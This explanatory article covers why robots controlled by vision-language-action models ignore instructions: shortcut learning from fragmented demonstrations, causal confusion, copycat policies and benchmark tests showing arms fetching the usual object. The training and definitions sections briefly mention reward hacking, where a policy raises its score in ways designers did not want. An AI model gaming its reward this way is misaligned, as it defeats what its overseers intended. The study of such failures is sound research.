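# Unwanted behaviours in robots run by vision-language-action models

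## What is a VLA-controlled robot, and which of its failures are in question?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a typed or spoken instruction into a robot's movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran two such models on real robot arms. They asked for an object that was in view and within reach but was not the one that usually went with the scene. With one model, the arm picked up the usual object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. With the other, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

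The arms worked, and nobody had tampered with the models. Something went wrong between the instruction and the choice of object, and finding where requires knowing a little about how a VLA model produces a movement.

### From image and instruction to movement

A well-documented example is π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), a model from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). At the start of each cycle, the model receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. Software splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an image encoder turns each image into tokens too, one for each patch. Inside the network, every token is a list of numbers in the same format, so a single network can process words and images together.

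That network is a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. π0 starts from PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Its layers use attention, which lets the model draw on information from other tokens as it processes each one. When this works, attention connects the word "ketchup" to the patch of the image that shows the ketchup, a connection researchers call grounding.

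The designers added an action expert to the vision-language model. This is a smaller set of weights (300 million parameters) that handles joint angles and movements and was not trained on web data. It starts with random values for the next 50 actions and refines them in ten passes into 50 usable actions, called an action chunk. The action tokens can draw on the image and word tokens but not the other way round, so the action expert gets information about the instruction only through the vision-language model.

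The robot then executes part of the chunk and the cycle starts again. On arms that take 50 commands a second, π0 runs 25 actions, or half a second of movement, before it receives new images. On slower arms it runs 16 actions in 0.8 seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this stretch without new images a "blind spot". It is short compared with the several seconds needed to fetch an object. Fetching takes many chunks, so a robot that delivers the wrong object had repeated chances to change course.

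The name "VLA model" and the basic method come from RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023. RT-2 had no action expert. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, divided each dimension of a movement (how far the gripper shifts, rotates and opens) into 256 bins, wrote the bin numbers as a string of tokens, and trained a vision-language model to output that string when asked what the robot should do. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran at only one to three cycles a second. Its appeal was that knowledge from the web carried over to the robot, which could pick out a rock to use as a hammer. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics.

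Newer designs differ in how the instruction reaches the part that generates movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares two models that are common in research on unwanted behaviour, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the action expert and the vision-language model share their attention layers. GR00T N1.7 has a separate 32-layer action module, which receives the vision-language model's output at intervals and, by default, uses the words only in every fourth layer. Neither model has a component dedicated to grounding, so any connection between a word and the right object has to come from training.

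### What training measures

Most VLA models learn by behaviour cloning. People steer a robot through a task, a computer records what the sensors registered and what the people did, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their actions. Li, Yin and colleagues give the objective in essentially this form:

$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\ell)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)\Big]$$

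$D$ is the collection of demonstrations, $\tau$ is one demonstration, and $\ell$ is its instruction. $o_{\le t}$ is everything the cameras and joint sensors have recorded up to time $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the person took at that time. A policy is anything that maps observations to actions. The policy here, $\pi_\theta$, is a network with parameters $\theta$, and it assigns a probability to the person's action. The logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. The minus sign turns this into a penalty, the sum adds the penalties over the demonstration, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the collection.

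The probability the policy assigns to an action may depend on the instruction, but the training objective doesn't require it to. No term in the objective measures whether the robot completed the task. If the image alone is enough to predict what the person did, the policy incurs no penalty for ignoring the instruction. It can then rely on shortcuts, which are features that predicted the right action in training without being the reason for it.

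Models with an action expert mostly use a different loss, called flow matching. In the notation of Wulff and Cangelosi, but with $s$ instead of $t$ to keep it apart from clock time, $x_1$ is the demonstrated chunk, $x_0$ is a chunk of random noise of the same length, and $x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_1$ is a blend, pure noise at $s=0$ and pure demonstration at $s=1$. The loss is

$$L_{FM}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,x_0,x_1}\Big[\lVert v_\theta(x_s, s, o) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2\Big]$$

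The difference $x_1 - x_0$ is the path from the noise to the demonstration, and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that path. The network makes this estimate from the blend, the value of $s$, and $o$, which is the vision-language part's encoding of the images and instruction. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true path. For example, suppose a single joint has a demonstrated value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.2. Halfway along, the blend is 0.3 and the true path is 1.0, so an estimate of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09. A working robot has no demonstration, so the model starts from noise and takes small steps along its own estimate (ten in π0).

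Flow matching starts from noise because people do the same task in more than one way. A network that predicted the average of going around a cup on the left and going around it on the right would steer into the cup. Starting from different noise leads to different complete movements instead. However, as a measure of what people want, flow matching has the same limits as the probability formula, because training still judges the network's output only against the recorded movement.

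### Training stages and models in use

The vision-language part of the model has usually already been pretrained on web data. Developers then train the whole model on varied robot demonstrations. For π0, these came to about 10,000 hours, drawn from 68 tasks on seven robot configurations and from some public data. Developers then fine-tune the model for a specific task, using about 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues say they want both kinds of data because polished demonstrations contain few mistakes and so teach the model little about recovering from them, while the broader, messier data include examples of recovery.

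Some developers add reinforcement learning, as Physical Intelligence did with *π∗0.6* (2025). The robot makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts or episodes, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score then partly determines what counts as good behaviour, and if it is faulty, the policy may learn to raise it in ways its designers did not want (reward hacking).

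By late 2026 companies were running VLA models outside the laboratory, though often still in trials. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2 in the summer (The Robot Report, *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control*, 2026) and version 2.5 in November. Version 2.5 reached 96% success in a factory trial of 200 tasks on Apptronik humanoid robots, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026), which summarises a report in Interesting Engineering. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apptronik humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

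Homes are harder for these robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid robots, running the company's Helix 2.5 model, completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the robotics firm Nomagic runs a VLA model in working warehouses and credits it with halving the number of human interventions its robots need. Since October, other companies have been able to apply to fine-tune Physical Intelligence's latest models on their own data and run them on their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, Physical Intelligence, 2026).

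The instruction can come from another model instead of a person. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu present a planning model that talks with people, works out the steps of a task and hands the movements to a VLA model. If the VLA model then takes the wrong object, the robot fails at the task even though the plan was correct.

Success rates like these measure how often a robot completes its tasks, but not what it would have done if someone had asked for something else in the same room. Researchers who test this mostly use public models such as π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, so their results are only indirect evidence about the commercial systems.

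### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of this testing takes place in LIBERO, a simulated robot arm with household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built it to study how robots accumulate skills (*LIBERO*, 2023). It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. A task counts as done when a formal condition is true in the simulator, such as the ketchup being in the basket.

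Three of LIBERO's four suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot has to put one of two identical black bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its position. In LIBERO-Object, it has to put one grocery item, such as alphabet soup or orange juice, in a basket, with other groceries nearby as distractors; *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) lists all ten tasks. LIBERO-Goal varies what the robot should accomplish. The fourth suite, LIBERO-100, has 100 tasks, but VLA researchers commonly use its ten longest as the fourth suite instead and call them LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

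Whether the robot needs the instruction depends on the suite. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one layout, with a cabinet, a stove, a wine rack, a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle and a box of cream cheese. The first image is practically the same whether the robot has to open a drawer, turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate, so it needs the instruction to tell which task to do. In LIBERO-Object, the layout alone identifies the task, as Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. A policy can therefore put the right item in the basket without using the item's name.

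Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence and counted how often π0.5 still completed the original task. On LIBERO-Object, its success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so it still completed the task in most episodes. On LIBERO-Goal, the rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, roughly what a policy would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. The same model can therefore appear to follow instructions on LIBERO-Goal and disregard them on LIBERO-Object, so a result from one suite can't be assumed to hold for the other.

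### Which behaviours count

In the failures in question, the robot does something coherent, and often skilful, that nobody asked for. All its parts work, and no attacker has tampered with its inputs or training data. This definition excludes failures caused by worn gears, doctored images or poisoned demonstrations.

Clumsiness also falls outside it, but is harder to separate because a success rate counts a dropped bottle and a neatly delivered wrong bottle as the same failure. Jiang and colleagues therefore counted committed approaches as well as completed tasks. When they asked π0.5 for a different item in LIBERO-Object, it approached the original item in 86.5% of trials and completed the task with that item in 69.5%. The unwanted behaviour occurred in the full 86.5%, including the 17% of trials in which the robot chose the wrong item and then failed to complete the task through clumsiness.

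A larger study, *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It ran twelve trained policies through 13,200 simulated episodes in which the robot had to choose among objects. In 84.6% of the failures, a wrong object had moved by more than 5 cm. Some of these objects could have been knocked accidentally, but the gripper records show that the robot usually grasped a wrong object in failed episodes, so most failures in these scenes were errors in choosing the object.

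A *wrong-object failure* means that the robot performs the requested action on an object nobody requested. The cause may be a *scene shortcut*, where the robot does the task usually paired with the scene regardless of the instruction, or an *instruction shortcut*, where it goes to the place where the named object stood in training, even if the object has moved. An onlooker may be unable to tell which shortcut is the cause, since the gripper can close on the wrong object in both cases. A robot can also fail by acting when it should do nothing. Jang and colleagues call it an *unintended action* when a robot without any instruction it could carry out selects a task from the scene and completes it. Reward hacking also counts as an unwanted behaviour, since the robot competently does something that the score measures but nobody wanted.

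These names describe the robot's behaviour but not its cause. The cause may lie in the model's internal computation, when the demonstrations were sound and the instruction reached the network, but the network computes the movement from something else. It may instead lie in the training objective, when the behaviour satisfies what training measured but people wanted something that training did not measure. Alignment researchers make a related distinction between inner misalignment, where the learned goal differs from the training objective, and outer misalignment, where the objective differs from what people want.

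One incident can have causes in both the training objective and the model's computation. When a training scene always comes with the same target, behaviour cloning does not penalise the model for ignoring the noun that names the target, which is a gap in the objective. Yet Jiang and colleagues could still identify the newly requested object from their models' internal activations with a simple classifier, so the information was present in the computation but did not steer the arm.

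Robots that start work without being told to show the same mixture. According to Jang and colleagues, the usual training data contain no example in which the right response is to hold still, so the training objective does not cover that case. What the robot does instead depends on what its network has learned. With an empty instruction and the same 200 starting states, the task π0.5 completed most often was putting the bowl on the plate, whereas NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.7 checkpoint most often put it on top of the cabinet.

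## Why does imitating demonstrations teach something other than the task?

A set of demonstrations usually fits more than one rule. Suppose a cup always stands on the same side of a bowl in the recordings, and the person always picks up the cup. A robot could learn to reach for the cup or for the spot beside the bowl. Both rules reproduce every recorded movement, so the behaviour-cloning loss doesn't distinguish between them. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on imitation learning from images, describes a robot that grasps the cup in all its training scenes only because of where the cup stands relative to the bowl. Such a robot fails when somebody moves the bowl.

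The problem comes from which features of the scene changed together across the demonstrations and which never changed. The person demonstrating did nothing wrong, so more careful demonstrations wouldn't help.

### Relevant and irrelevant factors

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give this a precise form. They treat an observation $x$, which includes the instruction, as the product of many underlying factors. The task-relevant factors $u$ are those that causally influence the correct action $y$, such as the instruction and the position of the object. All the others, such as the camera viewpoint and the background, are task-irrelevant factors $v$. By definition, the correct action depends only on the relevant ones:

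$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid u)$$

A policy $\pi_\theta$ has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on $v$ as well as $u$, so that $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \neq \pi_\theta(y \mid u)$. It can do so when $u$ and $v$ are not independent in the training data. If every request for a spoon comes with a yellow tablecloth, the tablecloth predicts the action as well as the word "spoon" does.

Xing and colleagues found this behaviour in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In simulation, they told each policy to put the spoon on the towel, a task from one part of OXE. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, which is a task found only in a different part.

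Researchers deliberately set up training data that led a real robot arm to follow the camera view instead of the instruction. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. All 40 demonstrations were therefore consistent with the rule "left camera, tissue bag". When the researchers asked for the snack bag but gave the model the left camera's view, the arm went for the tissue bag.

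People watched videos of the trials and scored each one 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction. With this kind of training data, π0 had an average shortcut score of 0.6 and succeeded in 20% of the swapped trials.

### Fragmented datasets

Large robot datasets have much the same structure as those 40 recordings. A laboratory typically records a few tasks with one robot in one room, and somebody later pools the recordings. Xing and colleagues found what they call fragmentation in 27 sub-datasets of OXE that other researchers had selected for quality. Most of the sub-datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset, and the images from different sub-datasets form clusters with little overlap.

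How much does the camera viewpoint reveal about the task in such a dataset? The answer needs two quantities, both in bits. The entropy $H(u)$ measures how uncertain $u$ is, and equals $\log_2 n$ if $u$ has $n$ equally likely values. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the amount by which seeing $v$ reduces that uncertainty. Xing and colleagues divide it by the average of the two entropies, which gives a number between 0 and 1:

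$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

Take two sub-datasets of equal size that share no objects and no viewpoints. Within each, assume that $u$ and $v$ are independent. To identify the value of $u$, one has to know which sub-dataset it came from, which takes one bit, and then which of that sub-dataset's values it is. Each sub-dataset supplies half the data, so

$$H(u) = 1 + \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2}, \qquad H(v) = 1 + \frac{H(v_1)+H(v_2)}{2}$$

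where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the sub-datasets. Since no viewpoint occurs in both, seeing the viewpoint settles which sub-dataset the episode belongs to. That is one bit of information about $u$. It yields nothing further, because the factors are independent within each sub-dataset, so $I(u,v) = 1$. If $C$ is the sum of the four within-set entropies, the two overall entropies add up to $2 + C/2$, and

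$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

With equally likely values, the formula gives:

| Values per factor in each sub-dataset | $C$ (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 0.2 |

Variety alone doesn't remove the shortcut. The normalised figure falls as variety grows, which Xing and colleagues take as a reason to collect more varied data, but the third column stays the same. With 16 objects in each sub-dataset, the viewpoint alone no longer identifies the object, so the policy has to use the instruction for part of the choice. But it can still use the viewpoint to rule out the 16 objects in the other sub-dataset. If someone asks for one of those objects from the "wrong" viewpoint, the policy has already ruled it out.

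If both sub-datasets contain the same viewpoints in the same proportions, a viewpoint no longer indicates which sub-dataset an episode came from, and the mutual information drops to zero. For partial overlap, Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on $\bar{I}$ that shrinks as the sub-datasets share more values. This limit doesn't hold in general, because it doesn't account for how often each sub-dataset contains the shared values. Suppose both contain the same two objects and the same two viewpoints, but one has the first object in 99% of its episodes and, independently, the first viewpoint in 99%, while the other has the reverse. Every value is shared, so the formula puts the limit at zero, yet the true normalised mutual information is about 0.86. Adding a few crossover episodes may therefore not be enough to remove the correlation between object and viewpoint.

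None of this explains why π0 relied on the camera when the instruction predicted the action just as well. Xing and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever factor differs more between the sub-datasets, and they support this with a linear model. For example, let the correct output be $y = u$, where $u$ is 1 in the first sub-dataset and −1 in the second, and let $v$ be 10 in the first and −10 in the second. The model predicts $w_u u + w_v v$, with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent increases $w_v$ ten times as fast as $w_u$ and ends at $w_u = 1/101$ and $w_v = 10/101$. These weights fit the data perfectly, since $1/101 + 100/101 = 1$, but $v$ supplies 99% of the prediction. If $u = 1$ and $v = -10$, the model outputs −0.98 when the correct answer is 1.

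In pretrained networks' representations of OXE, images from different sub-datasets are much further apart than their instructions are. A VLA model is far from linear, so this difference is only a plausible explanation for why the policies rely on images more than instructions. Xing and colleagues say they haven't identified which correlations the OXE-trained policies use.

### Changing the demonstrations

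The prediction about overlap is easier to test. In LIBERO-Spatial, Xing and colleagues removed one of the two bowls and built pairs of sub-datasets, giving each sub-dataset its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions and instructions. They trained each model on both sub-datasets in a pair, then tested it on each set of bowl positions from the other set's camera angles. The models were π0, the smaller VLA model MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions.

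In the most fragmented conditions, the models relied fully on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, brought success above zero. The models stopped using the shortcut before they could finish the task, so the success rate alone would not have shown the early improvement. Widening a range around a fixed centre also narrows the gap to the other range, which may partly explain why variety helped here. More bowl positions helped the two VLA models but not Diffusion Policy, which had no words to connect with those positions.

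Adding camera angles lowered MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests when each angle identified a single task. Its success fell to zero when each of ten tasks had its own angle, instead of all ten sharing two.

On the real arm, Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. The shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0, and success in the swapped trials rose from 20% to 75%. A policy could still have fitted all the new data by fetching the third object when the instruction named it and otherwise choosing the object from the camera viewpoint. π0 didn't learn that rule. Once it had to use the instruction for some episodes, it apparently used it for the rest. This is encouraging, since recording every object from every viewpoint would take far longer, but it is one experiment with ten trials per condition.

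Where new recordings are too expensive, software can alter the old ones. Xing and colleagues used an image-generation model to render each camera's footage from the other camera's position, which lowered the shortcut score to 0.15 and raised success to 55%. In other experiments, they swapped objects between images, and the policy then followed instructions more often. They haven't tried either method on a dataset the size of OXE, where the computing required and the flaws in generated images would matter more. They point out that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoided OXE and collected data in which some factors stay fixed while others vary systematically.

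### When the past predicts the next action

Some irrelevant factors arise because demonstrations unfold over time, and they would appear even in a perfectly balanced dataset. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but on the road it doesn't brake until the light comes on, which only its own braking can cause. They call this causal confusion, meaning that the policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to rely on the view of the road, such as a pedestrian ahead, to predict braking.

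Testing on held-out recordings, the usual safeguard in machine learning, doesn't catch a policy that has learned to brake when the car's brake light is on, because the light predicts braking in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving-simulator study that compared a policy given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The policy given the path predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and needed more than twice as many interventions.

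*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a related failure called the inertia problem. The network received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, because it is waiting at a light or in traffic. The network therefore associates zero speed with not accelerating, and once the car has stopped, it may not start again. Codevilla and colleagues countered this by also training the network to predict the speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as the state of the traffic light. In a later driving system, *TransFuser* (2022), a hand-written rule makes the car creep forward for a second and a half if it hasn't moved for 55 seconds, longer than a red light should last, unless the laser scanner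 detects something in front of it.

The general form of this failure is the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a recording in which a car waits at a red light and then drives off. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets every step right except the one at which the driver switches from brake to throttle. Its training loss is therefore very low, but when it controls the car, it stays stopped after the light turns green. They argue that the problem arises only when consecutive expert actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from what it observes.

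To test this, they trained policies on pairs of consecutive observations in six simulated control tasks, then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a simulated hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. Some imitators of a running "cheetah" never started to move. To fix this, they train the policy to remove from its internal representation any information about the previous action that isn't also present in the next one.

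Most VLA models receive only the current images and joint readings, which makes copying harder but also leaves out useful context. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of readings given to π0.5's action expert. When it received the last eight readings of the robot's position and gripper instead of one, success on multi-step kitchen tasks in simulation rose from 28.2% to 39.0%. A version that received the current reading eight times reached only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from real information about the past. Longer histories, of up to 96 readings, eventually lowered success, especially on tasks with knobs and switches. A short history is therefore useful, although it also makes copying easier.

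A model can also learn to infer from a single image which steps have already been done. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and Being-H0.5 on packing a fast-food order. Every training episode begins with two burgers on the table, and the demonstrator packs one burger and then the fries, so exactly one burger is left when the demonstrator turns to the fries. When the researchers started an episode with a single burger and the same instruction, the models skipped the burger and went straight for the fries, as if they had already packed one. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

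In a second test on the same task, the models were trained on "burger, then fries" and "burger, then drink", then asked for fries and then a drink. They tended to start with the burger anyway. π0.5 succeeded in 5% of attempts, GR00T N1.6 in 15% and Being-H0.5 in none, compared with 40% to 75% on the sequences from training.

The same researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm with 100 demonstrations of putting a lemon, or a lemon and a mangosteen, into a basket. With the mangosteen missing, the arm packed the lemon and then closed its gripper on empty air where the mangosteen usually lay. With the lemon already in the basket, the arm often froze. The researchers suggest that it froze because the image matched the middle of the task while the arm's resting position matched the beginning, and the two signals cancelled out. They did not directly test this hypothesis about the model's internals.

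### A correction that copies its own input

In the examples so far, the misleading input happened to predict the right action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the training label contains the input. To improve a finished VLA model without retraining it, the researchers added a small network, the correction head, whose output is added to the model's action. The head learns from moments when a human operator takes over. If the model's action is $a_b$ and the operator's is $a_h$, the head's label is the difference, $a_h - a_b$.

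It seems natural to show the head the action it is supposed to correct. Suppose the model wants to move a joint to 0.5 and the operator moves it to 0.7, so the label is 0.2. The head could learn that scenes like this one need an extra 0.2. But if it receives the 0.5 as an input, it can also produce the label by working out the operator's full action from the images and subtracting the 0.5. Writing $f(o)$ for the action it works out from the observation $o$, the robot then executes

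$$a = a_b + \big(f(o) - a_b\big) = f(o)$$

The large model's action no longer affects what the robot does, so the small head controls the robot alone in exactly the situations that were too hard for the large model. Guo and colleagues prove that, when the head receives $a_b$ as input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's action from scratch. More data of the same kind doesn't change this.

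In a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target, π0.5 alone succeeded in 57.5% of episodes. With a head that received the model's action, success fell to 40%, and in many failures the gripper hovered over the target, making small movements back and forth until time ran out. With a head that received the size of the model's intended step but not the action itself, success rose to 95%. The head also receives the images and joint readings from which π0.5 computes its action, so a large enough head could in principle reconstruct the action and cancel it anyway. Withholding the action probably works in part because the head is too small to do so.

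### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Researchers disagree about what to call these failures. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the copycat and inertia problems are cases of covariate shift, in which a policy meets different inputs in use than in training, although the right response to each input stays the same. The policy's own actions cause this shift. If a car brakes by mistake, the policy is likely to keep braking, because the recorded driver nearly always kept braking after starting to brake.

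They object in particular to the claim that a confounder, a common cause of the observation and the action, misleads the policy. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the policy could observe all the relevant variables, so plain behaviour cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert's behaviour.

For robots, much depends on whether the recordings cover every situation. No recording in the two-camera experiment shows a request for the snack bag from the left, and a million more recordings of the same two combinations wouldn't change that. The two camps also recommend similar remedies in practice. de Haan and colleagues let the policy act and use rewards or an expert's answers to find out which inputs matter. Spencer and colleagues run the policy in a simulator and correct for the situations its own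 actions lead to. Both go beyond the fixed set of recordings, which seems more important than what they call the problem.

The feedback that Spencer and colleagues describe also explains how small errors compound. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, as long as it is in situations like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it never recovers. A mistake at step $t$ then spoils all the remaining steps, and the expected number of wrong steps is roughly

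$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this comes to about 5 wrong steps. A policy that could recover at once would make only $\varepsilon T = 0.1$. DAgger, an older method, gets close to the lower figure by asking an expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches on its own, but it needs an expert available to answer. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can be enough if the demonstrations at least occasionally include every situation the policy will reach. The recoveries in π0's messier training data help for the same reason. Compounding explains why a robot drifts off course and fumbles, but not why the camera angle determined which bag π0 picked up.

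### Training on the purpose of a movement

If recorded movements leave their purpose unclear, another option is to add the purpose to the training signal. *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) does this with a method called intention distillation. A separate vision-language model, the teacher, receives a short segment of a demonstration along with the instruction and infers what the segment is meant to achieve. The researchers save the teacher's internal representation of that purpose, then train the VLA model's action expert to reproduce it halfway through its computation and use it when predicting the action. In half of the training updates, they block the action expert's direct access to the image and instruction, so that this information has to pass through the representation of the purpose. The robot doesn't need the teacher after training.

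With GR00T N1.7, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 64.3% to 84.7%. Much of the gain came from one task, placing an object in a basket, where success rose from 36% to 96%. The other three tasks improved by about 7 percentage points on average. On a real arm, success rose from 62.0% to 68.7%. In a controlled comparison, the purpose signal by itself raised success from the unmodified model's 61.5% to 76.0%, while an additional representation with no teacher signal lowered it to 57.0%, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain.

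The policy also depends on what the representation contains. When Lee and colleagues replaced its parts that distinguish tasks with those from a different task, average success fell from 84.5% to 45.2%.

These tests measure success at the requested task, and none of them pairs a familiar scene with an instruction to do a different task. The action expert still has to infer the purpose from the same images and instruction. If the left camera always appears with the tissue bag in the dataset, the action expert could learn to infer "move the tissue bag" from the camera angle. Intention distillation would then give the policy a clear representation of the wrong purpose, and correcting it would still require demonstrations in which the camera angle doesn't predict the task.

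## Does the robot follow the instruction or the scene?

A robot that fetches the ketchup when asked may have used the word "ketchup", or it may have recognised a table from which people always fetched the ketchup in training. The movement is the same in both cases, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the robot followed the instruction. To find out, researchers have to give it an instruction that differs from what people did in that scene during training.

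Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that every task in the standard LIBERO test has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and success condition as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a policy that memorised one movement per scene could get a very high score.

### Swapped objects and blank instructions

Zhou and colleagues tested a robot arm on putting the salad dressing in the basket, changing one thing at a time. When they put alphabet soup in the salad dressing's place, the arm grasped the soup. When they left the spot empty, the arm went there and grasped at air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm fetched the salad dressing almost exactly as before.

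These are individual examples, and the soup example is ambiguous. The arm may have done what people usually did in that scene, or it may have responded to the words "salad dressing" by going to the place where the salad dressing used to stand. The nonsense instruction is stronger evidence that the arm follows the scene, because a random string of letters can't refer to a place.

To measure how common such failures are, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with altered objects, positions, instructions and backgrounds. They ran 50 episodes per task with π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model. Success rates above 90% on the standard tests fell to nearly zero when objects changed places or the instruction asked for a different task. The main exception was π0.5, which still completed 38% of LIBERO-Goal episodes with the objects in new positions.

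*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven things, including the camera view, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction reduced performance less than almost any other change. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate variant of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, even though some of the new instructions were very roundabout. For example, "plate" was replaced with "the flat surface used for holding food".

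A model might cope with such wording because it understands language well, or because it hardly uses the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Object barely changed. They then asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and the success rate dropped almost to zero. In nearly all the episodes they examined, the arm fetched the original item. Results from LIBERO-Goal show that their conclusion, that models tend to ignore instructions completely, is too strong.

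### A different object in the same scene

Jiang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind. Each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes contains six objects, one of which is the usual target. The researchers told the models to pick up each of the other five in turn ("pick up the milk and place it in the basket") and changed nothing else. Every requested object was visible, within reach, and the usual target in another training scene, so the models had been trained to pick it up.

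Besides π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they tested two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. A world-action model learns to predict how the scene will change as well as which actions to take. The real-robot tests used six scenes with six objects each. All figures are percentages of trials:

| Model | Setting | Went for requested object | Succeeded with requested object | Went for usual object | Succeeded with usual object |
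|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5 | Real arm | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real arm | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Learning to predict the scene didn't make the world-action models follow the instruction. The robots also made the wrong deliveries skilfully. GR00T N1.7 completed the usual task in 98.5% of simulated episodes when instructed to do it, and in 90.9% when instructed to do something else.

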